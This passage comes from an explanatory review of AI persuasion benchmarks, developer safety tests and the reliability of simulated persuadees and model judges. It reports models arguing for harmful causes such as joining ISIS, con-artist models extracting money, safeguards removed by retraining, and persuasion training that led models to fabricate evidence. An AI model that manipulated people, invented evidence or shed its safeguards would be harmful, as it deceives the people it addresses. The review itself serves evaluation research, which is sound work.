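When the opponent is Mixtral, DeepSeek looks more than twice as persuasive as Llama, but when the opponent is Grok, it looks only a third as persuasive. Each figure is an average of only five games, so some of this variation is luck. Sakhawat and Sadab describe DeepSeek as the most damaging opponent for all seven of the other models, but their full results table shows that it took the largest share from only three of them. With different opponents, a different model could easily have won. For the same reason, a persuader that scores well against this year's models may score badly against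 next year's without getting any worse.

Sakhawat and Sadab also report that incremental requests work better than single ones. Persuaders took 61 per cent of the money in games with three or more separate payments, compared with 22 per cent for single requests. This comparison is misleading, because a game can only have three payments if the persuadee has agreed three times. A persuader who asked for small sums and got nothing wouldn't count as incremental. To find out whether asking in steps works better, the researchers would have to tell some persuaders to do it and others to make one large request, and include the failures.

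The findings on resistance have a similar weakness. Persuadees who asked for proof or credentials tended to keep more of their money, and those who flatly refused tended to keep slightly less. Asking for proof may be a better defence than refusing, but hard pressure from the persuader may also cause both the flat refusals and the losses.

### Counting attempts

In AREG, the persuader plays a fundraiser and not a scammer because models often refuse to act as scammers. A refusal would have counted as a failure to persuade, even if the model was perfectly able to do it. (As fundraisers, the models readily invented people in distress and whole charitable organisations.)

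Refusals make models hard to compare on a benchmark that reports only success rates. Suppose one model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and succeeds at 30 of the other 60, while a second attempts all 100 and succeeds at 40. The second has the higher overall success rate, but the first succeeded in half of its attempts. The success rates don't show whether the first model is more persuasive or refused the hardest tasks.

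*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures only whether a model is willing to attempt persuasion. Its benchmark, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, contains 600 statements in six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as murder and human trafficking. GPT-4o plays a person who doubts the statement, with a starting belief between 0 and 20 out of 100. The model under test is told to persuade this person and has three messages to do so.

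GPT-4o also judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade, and a smaller model checks for refusals. Each message therefore counts as an attempt, a refusal or neither. The score is the percentage of messages in each group. It doesn't depend on whether the persuadee changes its mind, because a message that fails with one listener may still work on a more vulnerable one, especially if someone sends it to a million people.

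All ten models attempted to persuade on every harmless topic, which confirms that they understood the task but doesn't distinguish between them. Only the Claude models sometimes refused to persuade on controversial issues or on weakening human control. The models differed most on plainly harmful topics. In their first messages, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion on a majority of these topics and Claude 4 Opus on about 30 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which attempted persuasion on most of them, argued for joining ISIS by appealing to the listener's wish for peace.

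Qwen3-32B often gave responses that were neither refusals nor attempts to persuade. For example, when it had to persuade someone to pose as a teenager and exploit children online, it talked about how the police use fake profiles to catch offenders. It isn't clear whether the model was avoiding the task on purpose or couldn't produce an argument for it. A benchmark with only two categories, refusal and attempt, would have misclassified these responses.

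The researchers then retrained GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, and its refusal rates on the harmful topics fell from 10–40 per cent to 0–3 per cent. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, because someone with access to retraining can often remove the refusals. The prompt introduced the task as a research study and told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, so the benchmark can't show whether any of these models would try to persuade people of such things without being told to.

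GPT-4o's judgements matched the majority view of three human raters 84 per cent of the time. The raters hardly agreed with each other when the topic was a harmless fact, which makes sense because a plain explanation of something true may or may not be an attempt to persuade. Kowal and colleagues also tried finer scales. They told GPT-4o to write with a particular strength of persuasion and had the judge guess the strength. The judge was right 86 per cent of the time with two levels, 58 per cent with three and 2 per cent with a hundred. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o can't write at a hundred distinguishable strengths. Either way, the results were a good reason to use a yes-or-no judgement.

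The models in this study are now old, and models' willingness to attempt persuasion can change quickly. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a follow-up on newer models, reports in its title that GPT and Claude improved and Gemini worsened. This does not show whether the newer Gemini models are more persuasive.

### What developers have tested

Companies that build models have also run persuasion tests for their safety reports. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* describes four, including the comparison with the forum ChangeMyView. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters read each post with one reply and scored the reply from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI calculated how often a random model reply would score higher than a random human reply.

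GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini won about 80 to 90 per cent of their comparisons with human replies, which OpenAI described as the 80th to 90th percentile of humans. It would have considered a result well above 95 per cent clearly superhuman. As with persuaders A and B, a model can win most comparisons with replies that are only slightly better, so the percentile doesn't show how large the models' advantage was. The raters hadn't written the posts, so their scores measure only perceived persuasiveness.

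In MakeMePay, a test similar to AREG, a model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. OpenAI ran 1,000 conversations per model and reported how often the con artist was paid and what share of the money it took. In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, GPT-4.5 was paid most often, in 57 per cent of conversations, but deep research, a system for long research tasks, took the largest share of the money, at 21 per cent. GPT-4.5's strategy was to ask for only two or three dollars, which it could usually get.

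OpenAI also separated ability from willingness by testing a version of o3-mini without its safety training. This version received payments in 79 per cent of conversations, more than the version with safety training. Testing only the safety-trained version would have understated the model's ability.

In a third test, MakeMeSay, a model has to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without GPT-4o guessing what the word is. The o3-mini system card notes that more intelligent models seemed to do better at this. Later results don't fit that pattern well. GPT-4.5 won 72 per cent of its games, while deep research won 24 per cent, fewer than the older GPT-4o. But deep research solved about 68 per cent of the problems on a software engineering test, 30 percentage points more than GPT-4.5. This supports the claim that skill in reasoning does not carry over to persuasion, although steering someone towards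 a word is an unusual form of persuasion, and a system built to write reports may be bad at casual conversation.

The GPT-4.5 card also said that OpenAI was reconsidering these tests, and noted that real-world influence depends on how well a model writes messages and on how people receive, personalise and repeat them. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks under its main safety policy. Tracked risks must meet several criteria, including being measurable and causing harm that is immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI no longer seemed to treat persuasion as a core risk.

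OpenAI has since brought persuasion back into its policies under the name "harmful manipulation". Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with new laws in California and the European Union, lists this as one of four serious risks. The company calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. This is sensible for influence operations, because a conversation with one model playing the persuadee can't reproduce a campaign that reaches thousands of people over months. But monitoring finds a problem only after people have encountered it, and developers can't easily use it to compare a new model with an old one before release.

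Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* confirms that the April 2026 version still covers it. Google DeepMind (2026) bases its tests on experiments with human participants, so the results don't depend on how realistically a model can play the person being persuaded.

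Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it stayed below the level that would trigger an alert. The comparison with earlier models is less informative than the one with the baseline. If each new model were slightly more manipulative than the last, none of the differences might be significant, and only a comparison with a fixed baseline would reveal the total increase.

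## Whether simulated people and model judges can replace real ones

Simulated persuadees are cheap and fast, and researchers can use them to replay a conversation with one message changed or to test persuasion that would be too dangerous to try on people. Many tests also use a model judge to score the conversations. Either the simulated persuadee or the judge can be reliable when the other isn't.

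A simulation can resemble people in its average outcome, so that simulated persuadees move about as far as real ones. It can also put persuaders in the same order, and it can respond as people do to each kind of argument, such as an emotional story or an expert's endorsement. Getting the average right doesn't guarantee the rest, as these invented figures show:

| Persuader | Main appeal | Shift in real people | Shift in simulated people |
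|---|---|---|---|
| A | Emotional stories | 12 points | 6 points |
| B | Practical details | 9 points | 9 points |
| C | Expert endorsements | 6 points | 12 points |
| Average | | 9 points | 9 points |

This simulation reverses the order of the persuaders, because the simulated people react too little to stories and too much to experts. Someone who compared only the averages would miss this. A charity that used the simulation to choose a persuader would pick C, the worst of the three with real donors.

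Simulated people can be less accurate for some uses than for others. If they always changed their opinions exactly twice as much as real people do, the simulation would overestimate the average change but still identify the best persuader. Training requires the most accuracy because it changes which arguments a persuader uses. If simulated people overreact to citations of experts, training on them will make the persuader cite experts more often.

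### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, compared simulated people with the specific people they were meant to represent. They had 391 participants in the UK use a five-point scale to give their views on universal basic income, weight-loss drugs and penalty shootouts in football. The participants then read three ChangeMyView comments on each topic, gave their views again and judged how convincing the comments were. Six language models then played each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality traits and starting views.

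For five of the six models, the average simulated final view was not detectably different from the real average. GPT-5 Mini came closest, with a difference of 0.01 points, because its errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its typical error for an individual was still 0.82 points, the second largest of the six.

Matching the average wasn't very difficult in this experiment, either, because participants' views changed little overall. A program that repeated everyone's starting view would also have come fairly close. When the models had to guess the starting views from the personal details, they could no longer predict the final ones. The simulated people also changed their views more often than real people did, but by smaller amounts. None of the models could rank the comments by how convincing people found them, though participants disagreed a lot about that too.

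Real people also differ in how their beliefs change during a conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, about half of the participants barely changed their minds. The others shifted a lot early on, then partly returned to their original views. A language model given ordinary instructions to play the person being persuaded reproduced these patterns poorly, scoring 64.7 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real participants.

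The researchers got a score of 81.3 by using a separate program to track the persuadee's beliefs. It stores probabilities for several connected beliefs, such as that short videos harm attention and that social media makes people stupid. A language model splits each message into separate claims and rates how far each one supports the persuader's position. The program uses these ratings to raise or lower the relevant probabilities, and the language model then puts the persuadee's new position into words.

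This looks promising, but another language model scored the responses for human-likeness. Human raters wouldn't necessarily show that the simulation is valid either, because a simulated persuadee can sound entirely human and still give in to arguments that wouldn't persuade a real person. Yet several studies described in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) treat people's failure to tell simulated responses from real ones as evidence of validity.

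### Customers who stay interested

Participants in these experiments had little to lose by changing their minds. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used conversations in which people were deciding whether to spend their own money. In these conversations, an AI sales agent for a Chinese matchmaking service talked to parents seeking a partner for an adult child. Of the 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

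Chen selected 374 of them, about half with a payment, and stopped each one at several points. At each point, a language model received the real conversation so far and a profile of the parent, then wrote the parent's next message. A model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

| Customers and stage | Real messages | Simulated messages |
|---|---|---|
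| Non-buyers, resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Non-buyers, considering | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Non-buyers, deciding to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Buyers, resisting | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Buyers, considering | 33.7% | 46.6% |

In one case, a real parent replied only "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much the service cost. On a scale from 0 for resisting to 4 for deciding to buy, the simulation put non-buyers 0.40 too high on average and buyers only 0.09 too high. Chen concludes that it reproduces buyers almost exactly. That seems too generous, since simulated buyers were considering the offer 13 percentage points more often than real ones, an error the average doesn't show.

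The simulation was most misleading just after the agent made a sales pitch, when 75 per cent of the simulated messages showed the parent considering the offer, compared with 45 per cent of the real ones. After a neutral question, the figures were about 5 and 4 per cent. Testing a sales agent on these simulated parents would therefore make pitching look far more effective than it is.

Chen also tried telling the simulator that parents might be uninterested, impatient or curt. This moved the overall average from 0.24 too high to 0.04 too low, but the average for non-buyers was still 0.10 too high, and the average for buyers was now 0.19 too low. According to Chen, the simulator could now act uninterested but still couldn't identify which customers should lose interest.

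No simulator could fully pass that test. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations up to this point. One is about to say she's busy and will never buy, while the other is about to ask the price and will pay. Without information about how the conversations end, a perfect simulator would give each reply half the time for both parents. It would look too keen for the non-buyer and too reluctant for the buyer, which is the pattern Chen found. Some of the remaining error may therefore be unavoidable. This problem doesn't affect the result about sales pitches, which doesn't separate buyers from non-buyers, but Chen reports that result only for the simulator without the extra instruction.

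Despite the paper's title, the comparison can't show whether simulated customers walk away, because it includes only points at which the real parent sent another message, not those at which a parent stopped replying. The results also come from one service, whose customers may refuse more indirectly than people elsewhere. However, a simulator based on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made nearly the same errors.

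### Different arguments move people and models

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested how models react to individual arguments. On ChangeMyView, posters publicly mark the replies that changed their view. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

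The models misjudged 41 to 46 per cent of the replies, while random guessing would have misjudged about half. GPT-5.5, the most accurate, scored 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The errors depended on the kind of argument. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42 per cent of real posters but only 24 per cent of simulated ones, averaged across the models. Signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, swayed the simulated posters too much. Replies that combined them with emotion and logic persuaded 57 per cent of real posters and 66 per cent of simulated ones. Real posters also favoured replies that introduced something new, while simulated posters favoured replies that shared more words with the original post.

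The figure for emotion is uncertain because only about 60 replies used emotion alone. If it holds more generally, a persuader that tells moving stories will do worse in simulation than with people, and one that mentions its credentials will do better, much like A and C in the invented table.

All eight models became harder to persuade when they were told to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster. When playing the poster, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted an unsuccessful reply in 38 per cent of its judgements and rejected a successful one in 8 per cent. When it was an observer, the rates were 9 and 38 per cent. A researcher who made a small change to the instructions could therefore turn simulated people from too easy to persuade to too hard to persuade without noticing.

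People might do badly at this task too. The models had only what the posters had written, and another person with the same opinion might have preferred a different reply. The study has no human readers for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the error is specific to models. Some of it probably is, because the models' judgments agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters'.

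### What the checks on Ψ-Bench show

Han and colleagues compared Ψ-Bench's judge and simulated persuadees with real people, and some of their results look much better. Their main measure is the *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen conversation that changed the person's mind a higher score than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two successful conversations score 7 and 5, and two unsuccessful ones score 6 and 3, the successful conversation scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

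On real ChangeMyView debates, the Ψ-Bench judge's scores for effect had an AUC of 96.0, which seems hard to reconcile with the poor results from the same forum in the study of paired replies. The judge most likely did better because it could read how the poster reacted. Recognising that someone has been persuaded when they say so is much easier than predicting it from the argument alone. Han and colleagues didn't test the judge's effect scores on counselling sessions because that dataset doesn't include the patients' reactions.

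The AUC of 96.0 is therefore good evidence that a model can judge how a finished debate on this forum turned out. It doesn't show that a model can predict whether an argument will work. It also doesn't show that a score of 6 means the same amount of persuasion in a simulation as in real life, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores and would be the same if the judge added a point to every score.

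A judge can also rely too much on what people say. More than a third of the people who agreed to donate in the annotated PersuasionForGood conversations gave nothing. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, found a similar problem in a game where 42 people talked with AI agents and then chose whether to cooperate with them or cheat. Eight models predicted the choices. Reading the conversation as well as the earlier choices raised the models' accuracy from 76 to 95 per cent for people who did what they had said, but lowered it from 65 to 17 per cent for people who didn't. Across all rounds where people had announced a choice, accuracy rose only from 73 to 74 per cent.

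To test the simulated persuadee, Han and colleagues removed the poster's last message from each real debate, had a language model write a replacement, and had the judge score the result. The AUC was 60.5 without a persona and 66.9 with one based on the poster. Even with the persona, the scores ranked an unsuccessful debate above a successful one in about a third of pairs. The 66.9 is more relevant to Ψ-Bench than the 96.0 because the benchmark's persuadees are all simulated.

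In a further check, five people debated a persuader model and described themselves. A language model then played each of them in debates on the same topics with the same persuader. Across 50 conversations, the average effect score was 4.94 with the real people and 4.77 with the simulated ones, and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.45. With so few conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.65.

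These results support using the simulation to roughly estimate the average. But Han and colleagues used only one persuader, so the check can't show whether the simulation ranks persuaders correctly, which is the main purpose of a benchmark. The scores for the real conversations also came from the model judge instead of the participants' own reports. In the benchmark, DeepSeek-v3.2 was both the judge and the simulated persuadee. If it tends to misread certain replies, it could write such replies as the persuadee and then misread them as the judge.

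### Changing the simulator or the test

If simulated people were good substitutes for real ones, it shouldn't matter much which model played them. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested this on customer-service tasks such as returning an order. They always used GPT-4o as the service agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent completed 67.0 per cent of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

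They also gave 18 of the tasks to real people. The agent succeeded 45 per cent of the time with participants in the United States, close to its 50 per cent average on those tasks with simulated customers. The differences were again larger on individual tasks. The agent succeeded only 39 per cent of the time with people on tasks with a 60 per cent success rate in simulation, and 31 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed in simulation. Part of the second gap is expected, because the agent can fail a task five times in a row by chance. The typical gap between simulated and real success rates was about 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

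This study shows that simulated people can be misleading even when they have no reason to resist, but it isn't about persuasion, since these customers wanted the agent to succeed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* did study persuasion, and found that the choice of simulated persuadee changed the ranking of the persuaders. When the persuadee was an ordinary language model, it moved towards the position of a naive persuader, while the persuadee with stored beliefs moved slightly away from it.

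How models rank also depends on the test. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published persuasion tests, including MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, on the same 15 models. They used the same simulated persuadee and the same judge in every test that needed one. Even so, seven different models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation among the eight tests that gave consistent results was only 0.25.

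Refusals explain part of the disagreement between tests, because a refusal counted as zero and the more capable models often refused manipulative tasks. But refusals lowered the agreement by only about a quarter, and random variation is unlikely to explain the rest of the disagreement. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, and the more capable models mostly did better on them. Most tests of manipulation had no such link with general ability. A high score on one test is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the model would be on a different kind of task, even when neither involves real people.

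### Training against a simulated persuadee

A flawed simulation does more damage in training than in testing, because training selects whatever scores best. Suppose ten messages would each move real people by five points, but move the simulated persuadee by anywhere from two to nine. Training will favour the message that scored nine, although its advantage comes entirely from the simulation's error. A persuader trained on the parents in Chen's simulation would probably learn to make more sales pitches, since those parents kept showing interest after each one.

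A persuader that trains against only one simulated persuadee has many chances to find that model's particular weaknesses. ToMAP, for example, had its largest advantage over ordinary training against the persuadee it had trained with. Such weaknesses can be serious, as the title of *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026) indicates.

Training can also make a persuader less honest. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, rewarded models only for changing another model's belief. After training, the models fabricated evidence more than four times as often per game as before. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive to real people. A persuader could therefore learn to lie in simulation without becoming more persuasive to real people.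 The best remedy Wei and colleagues tried combined guidance on honest strategies with a penalty for dishonest ones, but they still had difficulty making the models more honest without making them less persuasive.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a training method that checks the simulated persuadee's underlying belief during the conversation, so the persuader gets feedback before the final outcome. The persuader learned to work out the persuadee's position before trying to change it, and remained effective against models it hadn't trained with.

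This suggests that the persuader learned more than the quirks of one model. It is weaker evidence about how people would respond, because models seem to react to arguments more like one another than like people. Training with several simulated persuadees helps with weaknesses specific to one of them, but it can't correct a weakness they all share, such as reacting too little to emotion.

### Which questions need people

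Simulation is good enough for many questions about the persuader's own behaviour, such as whether a model agrees to promote something harmful, invents evidence, repeats itself or asks questions before it argues. Researchers can also use it to discard weak designs before they pay for a human study. A model is the right persuadee for testing whether one AI agent can talk another into something, as long as it's the model people will use.

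Researchers need real people to measure how far views move, whether a promise leads to a payment, when someone stops replying, and how much of the effect remains a month later. They also need real people to learn which kinds of appeal work, at least until simulated persuadees react to appeals more as people do.

Ranking persuaders could move from the second group to the first. To test this, researchers could take a strong, a middling and a weak persuader from a simulated benchmark, have each talk to a few hundred real people, and see whether the ranking stays the same. They would have to repeat the test for any persuader trained in that simulation, because it is the most likely to have learned to exploit the simulation's errors.

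Researchers can't ethically test harmful persuasion on people, so for such topics they have to rely on simulation without knowing how large its errors are.
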